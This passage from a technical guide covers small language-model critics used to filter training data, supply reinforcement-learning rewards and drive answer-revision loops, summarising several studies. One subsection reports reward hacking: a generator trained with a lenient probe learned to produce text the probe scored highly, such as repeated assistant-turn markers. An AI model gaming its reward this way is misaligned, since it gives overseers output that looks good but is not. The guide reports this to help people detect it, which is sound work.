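
### Selecting training data

Developers also use critics to choose training examples for a new generator. The pass-mark arithmetic is the same as for filtering answers, but mistakes have different consequences. Losing a good example hardly matters if there are plenty of others, so the pass mark can be high. But a bias in the critic can affect everything the new generator writes.

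*FineInstructions* (2026) provides a direct measurement of what a small critic contributes. Its method turns large collections of text into questions with answers for training new models. A fine-tuned critic with 3.8 billion parameters, Flow Judge, scores each pair, and the filter keeps those with at least 4 out of 5. The comparison covers models trained with and without the filter, on a smaller and a larger collection:

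| Test | 23 billion tokens: unfiltered → filtered | 300 billion tokens: unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval, mostly knowledge and reasoning | 30.1 → 31.7 | 33.3 → 33.0 |
| MixEval, hard questions | 20.2 → 19.2 | 21.8 → 21.8 |
| MT-Bench-101, conversations | 2.6 → 2.8 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| AlpacaEval, filtered model's win rate against unfiltered | 46.5% | 61.4% |

The paper concludes that filtering brings further improvement. This holds for the models' writing, at least on the larger collection, where the filtered model won 61.4% of direct comparisons, but there is little sign of better knowledge or reasoning. Language models grade the two tests that improved most, so some of the gain may come from preferences that the critic and the graders share.

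Other evidence also suggests that filtering matters less than the model that writes the data. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, planted errors in generated training data to count how many each filter caught. The size of the generator had the largest effect on the quality of the models trained on the data, and filtering had a meaningful but smaller effect.

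In the study, a filter for invented facts and a filter based on a reward model rejected mostly different examples, so neither could replace the other. Identifying what was wrong with a rejected example before regenerating it recovered more usable data than just trying again. Stronger judges also caught unfaithful text better when they could see the exact source passage it was based on, which is another reason for the shop to include the relevant refund rule in the critic's prompt.

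A filter that helps with one dataset may not help with another. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) used a reward model to filter four of its largest datasets for training the Selene critic. The effect varied, so a separate training experiment on each dataset determined the cutoff and whether to use the filtered version.

If the shop wants to fine-tune its own generator, it can run a small version of that experiment. It trains one copy on replies the critic passed and another on the same number of replies chosen at random, then has staff compare the drafts without knowing which copy wrote which. It should also compare the average length of replies before and after filtering. If the replies that passed are much longer, the critic may be selecting for length, and the new generator will learn to write long replies too.

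### Using verdicts as rewards

Developers can also train a generator with reinforcement learning, using the critic's verdicts as rewards. This takes thousands of verdicts, so a small, fast critic is attractive.

The simplest use of a critic is to check answers against a reference. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from several subjects, using FARE to decide whether each answer matched the known one. With FARE-20B as the checker, Qwen2.5-7B's average over six benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.2. That was 14.1% (between 5 and 6 points) higher than with a program that only compares the text. With FARE-8B, the average was 8.8% higher than with the program.

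Open-ended answers need a rubric instead of a reference. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a very small critic could apply one. Theirs reads its verdicts from the internal states of Qwen3-1.7B, much as INSPECTOR does:

1. GPT-4o marked 500 answers to science questions, deciding whether each answer met each criterion in its question's rubric. This gave 3,766 labels and cost about $2.43.
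2. A simple classifier learned to predict these labels from the internal state at the last token of the prompt.
3. During training, the classifier estimated the probability that an answer met each criterion. The weighted average of these probabilities was the reward.

The researchers call this kind of critic a probe. They used it to train a 4-billion-parameter generator on 1,600 questions, then repeated the training with an untuned Qwen3-8B that wrote out a yes or no for each criterion. GPT-4o graded both generators on 100 new questions:

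| Source of the reward | Generator's score | 95% range | Judging time | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 | – | – |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 | 2.3 hours | 8 h 52 min |
| Untuned Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 | 25.0 hours | 11 h 12 min |

The speed advantage is clear. Qwen3-8B needed 10.7 times as much judging time, but the whole run took only 1.26 times as long because many verdicts ran in parallel and the rest of the training took the same time. The quality advantage is uncertain because the two ranges overlap widely and each result comes from a single training run.

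GPT-4o also supplied the probe's training labels and graded the final answers, which favours the probe. A blind comparison by members of the research team gives some reassurance, since they preferred the probe-trained generator's answer on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained generator's on 6. But they didn't compare the two trained generators with each other.

#### An accurate critic can give poor rewards

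Xie and colleagues also built a larger probe from Qwen3-8B in the same way. It was more accurate than the 1.7B probe on a fixed set of answers, with an F1 score of 0.864 against 0.835, but the generator trained with it scored only 0.506.

The likely reason is that the larger probe gave nearly every answer full marks. In all eight groups of four answers that the researchers checked late in training, every reward was above 0.95. The generator can learn very little through GRPO when the rewards in a group are so similar. It had learned to write text that the probe scored highly but a reader wouldn't like. For example, one answer kept repeating the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o gave it a score of 0.

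Zhang and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy can differ from its usefulness for training. They used untuned models to reward two small generators, which they tested on medical and scientific questions. Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 produced better generators than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the scores were not consistently more accurate. Finer scores separate answers that true-or-false verdicts would leave tied. Judging all the criteria in one call took less compute, but it produced a better generator in only 6 of 16 comparisons and made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more lenient.

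Before a long training run, a team should have the critic score several answers to each of about 100 questions and check how often answers to the same question get different scores. During training, someone should read a sample of the highest-scoring answers, because if the generator has learned to exploit the critic, the answers that do so will be among them.

### Verdict first or critique first

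Writing the critique first, as Prometheus does, helps only if the critique is right. Zhang and colleagues compared three formats for the judge that supplies the rewards: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best generator in 12 of 16 settings, counting two ties, and in all 8 settings with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. These are that judge's results with one of the two generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B:

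| Format | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 0.140 | 0.266 | 0.371 | 0.302 |
| Verdict alone | 0.149 | 0.257 | 0.398 | 0.340 |
| Verdict, then critique | 0.153 | 0.275 | 0.414 | 0.346 |

The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. That could explain why the first row is mostly the lowest, but not why the last row beats the middle one. A critique can't change a verdict the judge has already written, so that difference must come from the prompt's wording or from chance. Many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. With the larger gpt-oss-20B as the judge, verdict-first was best in only 4 of 8 settings.

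Giving the verdict first also made the judges more lenient. They correctly passed more of the criteria that an answer met, but wrongly passed more of those it failed. This may do no harm in a reward, where only the differences between answers count, but it could make a filter let more bad replies through.

Whether to leave out the critique also depends on the critic. On five tests of pairwise comparison, Xu and colleagues found that leaving it out raised FARE-8B's average from 66.0 to 69.2. FARE-20B's average fell only from 72.6 to 72.1, but its score for finding the faulty step in a mathematical solution fell from 84.4 to 73.3. For FARE-20B, leaving out the critique also removed the private reasoning it normally does before answering.

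A team should test these formats on its own labelled drafts, unless its critic was trained on only one format, as Prometheus was. If verdicts alone are accurate enough, the team can request a verdict on every draft and a critique only for the drafts that fail.

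## Revising answers with a critic's feedback

A filter can only choose among answers that the generator has already written. If every draft asks the customer to pay the postage, so does the best one. A written critique can lead the generator to produce something better, usually in a loop:

1. The generator writes an answer.
2. The critic judges it and writes a critique.
3. If the verdict is bad, the generator receives its own answer along with the critique and rewrites it.
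4. The critic judges the new version.
5. The loop stops when the critic passes a version, when the generator finds nothing to change, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose draft A, the warm reply that gets the postage wrong, goes through this loop. The critic gives it a 2 for the postage error and suggests a prepaid label. The generator replaces the faulty sentence and keeps the apology. The critic gives the new version a 5, and the shop sends it.

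The same loop can spoil a good draft. Suppose a first draft promises the refund and includes the label, but the critic gives it a 3 because it "could say more about what happens next". The refund policy doesn't say how long a refund takes, so the generator makes up a promise that the money will arrive within two working days. The critic scores the more detailed version higher and passes it, which commits the shop to a deadline it may not meet.

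Whether revision pays depends on how often each of these happens. Let *g* be the share of drafts that are good at first. The critic flags a share *c* of the bad drafts and a share *f* of the good ones. Rewriting fixes a share *r* of the flagged bad drafts and spoils a share *s* of the flagged good ones. One round then changes the share of good drafts by

(1 − *g*) × *c* × *r* − *g* × *f* × *s*

On the shop's 300 test drafts, the critic flagged 42 of the 60 bad drafts and 15 of the 240 good ones. If rewriting fixes half of the 42 and spoils a third of the 15, the shop gains 21 good drafts and loses 5, so the share of good drafts rises from 80% to 85%. If 92% of the drafts were good to begin with, the same rates would raise that share by less than one percentage point.

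### Noticing, explaining and advising

A useful critic must notice that an answer is wrong, say what is wrong with it, and do so in a way that helps the generator fix it. In an example from the Shepherd paper, a user asked for great investments with no risk at all, and a model recommended the stock market, mutual funds, bonds and real estate. Alpaca missed the error and praised the answer. ChatGPT explained that every investment carries some risk. Shepherd also objected, and it suggested safer choices the generator could use in a revision: certificates of deposit, government bonds and money market funds.

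Wang and colleagues graded critiques on a 7-point scale. A critique that correctly calls an answer wrong gets a 6 if it identifies the most important errors, and a 7 if it also makes suggestions that are easy to act on. Human raters gave more 7s to Shepherd's critiques than to ChatGPT's.

Shepherd's wrong verdicts were also more frequent, and they are especially harmful in a revision loop. In another example, a model correctly answered that frogs eat insects and other small invertebrates, and that some species also eat plants. Shepherd called this inaccurate and proposed replacing it with the claim that some frogs live mainly on plants, fruits and vegetables. A generator that followed this advice would have made its answer worse.

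Shepherd's tests all compare critiques, and none of them has a generator rewrite an answer. The appendix contains annotation guidelines and examples of graded critiques, but no test of revised answers. The win rates against ChatGPT therefore don't measure whether Shepherd's critiques improve answers.

Accurate verdicts don't guarantee useful advice either. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques of mathematics solutions, all with correct verdicts. On AIME 2025, a difficult American school competition, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the generator's accuracy after one revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%, compared with 14.4% without any revision. The critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and much of its advice was vague or just restated the problem.

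### Nine chances to revise

JETTS, the benchmark that tested critics on reranking, also tests them on refinement. The generator started from its greedy answer and could revise it up to nine times. Each time, it received the critic's score and explanation and was told to reply "No revision needed" if the explanation included no improvements to make. The critic then chose the best answer from the original and its revisions. There were at most ten to choose from, the same number as in the reranking test.

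Zhou and colleagues compared the result with both of the simpler methods and kept the less flattering ratio:

δ = min( *p*_revised / *p*_reranked, *p*_revised / *p*_greedy )

Each *p* is the average result of the final answers. If the greedy answers are right 50% of the time, reranked answers 55% and revised answers 53%, then δ is 53/55, or 0.96. Revision is worth its cost only if δ is above 1. Six critics could both score single answers and write critiques:

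| Critic | δ, averaged over tests and generators |
|---|---|
| Themis 8B | 0.996 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.976 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B (larger critic) | 0.966 |
| SFR-Judge 70B (larger critic) | 0.951 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.943 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.941 |

Every critic scored below 1, so on average one of the simpler methods did at least as well. The losses were largest in instruction following, where they reached 10%.

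The order of the critics in this table means little, because each critic's revisions are compared with its own reranking result as well as with the greedy answers. A good reranker like SFR-Judge 70B therefore has a higher baseline to beat. A critic that never prompted a revision would score exactly 1.0 if its reranking was worse than the greedy answers, as Themis's was on average. Taking the lower of the two ratios each time also pulls the averages down slightly, even when revision makes no difference, so Themis's 0.996 probably means its feedback had almost no effect.

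Zhou and colleagues give several reasons for the poor results. The generators revised little. Llama 3.1 8B revised much more than the others, usually either very few times or all nine, but the final choice was still most often the original answer. Revisions also stayed close to the original, so the best of them was worse than the best of ten separately sampled answers. Prometheus 2 7B prompted the most rewriting, but the results were no better.

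The researchers also read more than 100 revisions and found two common faults. Critics gave high scores to wrong answers that were easy to follow, so their feedback did not prompt the generator to correct them. They also criticised minor points of style in correct answers, and the resulting rewrites sometimes made those answers wrong. The bias towards polish that distorts a critic's verdicts thus also affects its feedback.

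### Rewarding critiques that lead to correct answers

The critics in JETTS had learned to judge answers, not to improve them. RefCritic addresses this with reinforcement learning and two rewards:

*R* = *R*_verdict + λ × *R*_revision

*R*_verdict is 1 if the critic is right about whether the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. *R*_revision is the share of correct answers among eight rewrites that the generator produces using the critique. It counts only when the original answer was wrong and the critic judged it wrong. If λ is 1, a critique that meets this condition and leads to three correct rewrites earns 1 + 0.375.

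Eight rewrites per critique are expensive, so Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with λ = 0 and then 300 with λ = 1. They built two critics with 14 billion parameters, one from Qwen2.5-14B and one from a version of it trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning (R1-14B below). Each starting model also served as the generator for its own critic. In the tests, the generator revised once, and only if the critic judged its answer wrong. The last two columns show what the same models achieved by voting on eight answers instead:

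| Generator and test | One answer | After one revision | Majority of 8 | Majority of 8, after the critic removes answers it judges wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | 14.4% | 21.2% | 19.2% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2024 | 13.7% | 23.0% | 16.5% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 55.7% | 52.2% | 57.3% |
| R1-14B, AIME 2025 | 49.1% | 56.3% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
| R1-14B, AIME 2024 | 67.6% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.4% |
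| R1-14B, OlympiadBench | 77.7% | 80.3% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

In the main baseline, the untrained model criticised its own answers. This gained nothing or almost nothing with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.9 to 2.9 points with R1-14B. RefCritic clearly did better, but the AIME figures are rough because each year's exam has only 30 problems.

Revision beat a plain vote over eight answers for the weaker generator but lost to it on all three tests for the stronger one. When most answers are wrong, voting has few correct ones to choose from, but a good critique can supply what the generator is missing. The two methods don't use equal compute. Eight answers usually take more than two answers and a critique, though R1-14B's critiques also took substantial compute, having grown to about 8,000 tokens by the end of training. The paper doesn't include a fair test, which would give resampling the same number of tokens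 as revision.

Most of RefCritic's gain came from the verdict reward. With Qwen2.5-14B, training for another 300 steps on that reward alone gave 19.6%, 21.7% and 53.6% on the three tests, so the revision reward added only 1.3 to 2.1 points. With R1-14B, the second stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and slightly lowered the other two results. A team that can't generate thousands of rewrites can therefore get much of the benefit by rewarding correct verdicts, as J1 does.

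The critics were trained only on mathematics, and they helped less in other subjects. One revision raised R1-14B's score from 51.0% to 54.1% on a programming test and from 58.7% to 59.3% on difficult science questions.

### Learning from which version people would prefer

Customer letters have no answer key to count correct rewrites against. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replaced the key with a preference between the old answer and the new one. Their method, RCO (refinement-oriented critique optimization), works as follows:

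1. The critic writes four critiques of an answer.
2. The generator uses each critique to write five revised answers.
3. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger general model, compares each revised answer with the original in both orders. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.
4. The average of these ten results is the critique's utility, *CU*.

Training then changes the probability of each critique *c* towards a target:

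log( *p*_new(*c*) / *p*_old(*c*) ) = *CU*(*c*) / β − log *Z*

*Z* is the average of exp(*CU*/β) over the four critiques, and β controls the size of the change. If the utilities are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and β is 1, the best critique should become about 33% more probable and the others about 11% less probable. The loss is the squared distance from these targets, so training raises the probability of a much better critique more than that of a slightly better one.

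The researchers trained five critics of 7 to 13 billion parameters on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and programming. The generators ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, the team also trained each critic with DPO on critiques that a model preferred, without looking at the revisions. The table gives the share of revised answers that GPT-4 preferred to the originals, with ties counting as half:

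| Critic | Untrained | Trained on preferred critiques | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.7% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| UltraCM 13B | 63.6% | 73.8% | 78.8% |

The most informative baseline is a generator that rewrites its answer without a critique. GPT-4 preferred these rewrites to the original answers 72.6% of the time. Three of the five untrained critics led to lower rates. The best RCO critic raised the rate by about 12 points over the baseline, slightly above the 82.2% achieved with an untrained Llama 3 70B critic.

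GPT-4 may rate revised answers higher for their length or polish, so the tests with known answers are a useful check. On school arithmetic, the generators averaged 42.1% on their first answers, 54.4% after rewriting without a critique and 71.0% after rewriting with critiques from the Llama 3 8B critic trained by RCO. Some of this gain may come from the critic solving the problem and passing on the answer, since Llama 3 8B is better at arithmetic than the Llama 2 generators. On a basic programming test, the averages were 35.8%, 37.2% and 41.1%, in the same order.

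People also compared the results for 200 answers. Of the three rival critics, the one trained on preferred critiques wrote the critiques people liked most, but its revised answers were no better than the other two's. Its critiques analysed errors thoroughly but gave vaguer suggestions. RCO's revised answers won 47.5% of comparisons with that critic's and lost 27.0%, and the rest were ties. A team choosing a critic for revision should therefore compare the revised answers as well as the critiques.

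An organization that wants to keep its data private could use RCO without the larger judge, because results were about as good when the starting critic decided which version was better. However, the study has no resampling baseline. It compared each revised answer only with the first answer, never with a second one written from scratch.

### Training a critic for one generator

A critique that helps one generator may not help another. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. A judge model rated larger critics' critiques as better, but on average they helped the same generator improve hardly more than smaller critics' critiques did. Given the same critiques, larger generators followed them more closely than smaller ones and improved much more. Using a larger generator may therefore help more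 than using a larger critic.

Their training method uses a reward called TAIScore. A large general model, gpt-oss-120B, receives the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision, and gives a score from 1 to 10. The score depends on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it, whether that aspect improved and whether the revision still fits the request. Scoring only the final answer would reward the critic for improvements that the generator would have made anyway.

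The critic and the generator were both Qwen3-8B, and the tasks were creative writing and long research reports. In the most direct test, the generator revised the same first answers with different kinds of feedback. The first answers averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing test that a model grades:

| Feedback given to the generator | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| A TAIScore critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
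| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| Untuned gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for good critiques | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better final answers | +2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

This comparison is the clearest evidence that the content of a small critic's feedback matters, because only the feedback changed. About a third of the total gain came without any critique. Teams testing a revision loop should include a no-critique condition so that they don't credit the critic with the effect of a second attempt.

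Kim and colleagues then used the revisions to train the generator, with each improved version as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The trained generator scored 75.96 when answering without a critic or revision. Three rounds of alternately training the critic and the generator raised this to 76.72. On research reports, the share of expected key points covered rose from 71.9% to 76.1%.

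Part of the benefit carries over to other generators. Critics trained for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-8B to 74.62 and 75.08, compared with 75.96 for its own critic. A team that changes its generator can therefore keep using its critic for a while, though the gain will probably be smaller. The baselines were otherwise strong, but this study didn't compare revision with resampling either.

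### A critic that rewrites the answer itself

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had the critic rewrite the answers. One model writes a rubric for each answer, averaging about eight items. A second model takes one item at a time and writes a score, a reason, a suggestion and a new version of the answer. The researchers fine-tuned versions with 4, 7 and 9 billion parameters on reasoning and mathematics questions. GPT-5 wrote the roughly 1.2 million training examples for the second model, and the team kept only the examples whose scores matched those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

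GPT-5 then graded the answers before and after rewriting, on the same rubric item:

| Model | Improved | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 69.5% | 10.8% |
| CriticGen, from Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untuned | – | 4.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B, untuned | 73.8% | – |

Training clearly helped the 7-billion-parameter model, but a larger untuned model matched or beat it on each measure. The grades don't show whether more answers became correct. A rewrite can improve an answer's clarity under one rubric item while breaking a calculation that another item covers. With eight rubric items, the user gets eight separate rewrites, and the test doesn't cover combining them.

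A second experiment used the 4-billion-parameter version to test which parts of the critic's output matter. The full version, which gives reasons and suggestions as well as a rewrite, improved 73.5% of answers. A version trained only to rewrite improved 62.4%, one without reasons improved 60.5%, and one without suggestions improved 61.6%. Reasons and suggestions therefore helped only in combination. This experiment also did not include a comparison with resampling.

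### When to revise, resample or stop

None of these four training studies compared revision with fresh answers at equal compute, so a team has to make that comparison itself. A rewrite and a fresh draft each take one generation, but revision also needs a written critique, while resampling needs only a verdict. The same compute therefore produces more fresh drafts than rewrites.

The shop can take 100 flagged drafts that staff agree are bad. For each one, the generator writes a revision using the critique, a revision without it and a fresh draft from the customer's message. Staff then judge all three without knowing which is which. Suppose 55 of the revisions with the critique are good, compared with 35 of the revisions without it and 45 of the fresh drafts. The critique then produces 20 more good replies than revising without it, but only 10 more than starting over. If the budget allows two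 fresh drafts for each revision, the shop should also test that option, with the critic choosing between the two. It should also have the generator revise 50 good drafts that the critic flagged by mistake, using the critiques, and count how many become bad.

Revision makes the most sense when the critique contains something the generator missed, such as the postage rule. It also suits long documents with one faulty paragraph, because starting again would discard the good paragraphs too.

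Resampling is the better first choice when mistakes are random, when answers are short, or when a program can check the answers or count votes among them. It also suits a critic whose verdicts are more reliable than its explanations. The JETTS results support resampling particularly for older critics, because their revisions varied less than separate samples did.

Drafts that the critic passes should stay as they are, because rewriting them risks adding errors that the critic may miss. For the rest, one revision is a sensible limit, with a second only if the new critique names a different error. The program should keep the original draft and have the critic compare it with the revision twice, swapping their order the second time. If the two verdicts conflict, a person should decide.

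An ordinary program can also list every amount, date, deadline and link that appears in the revision but not in the original or the shop's policy. That check would have caught the invented promise of a refund within two working days. If a draft still fails after the second revision, a member of staff should write the reply, using the critiques to see what went wrong.
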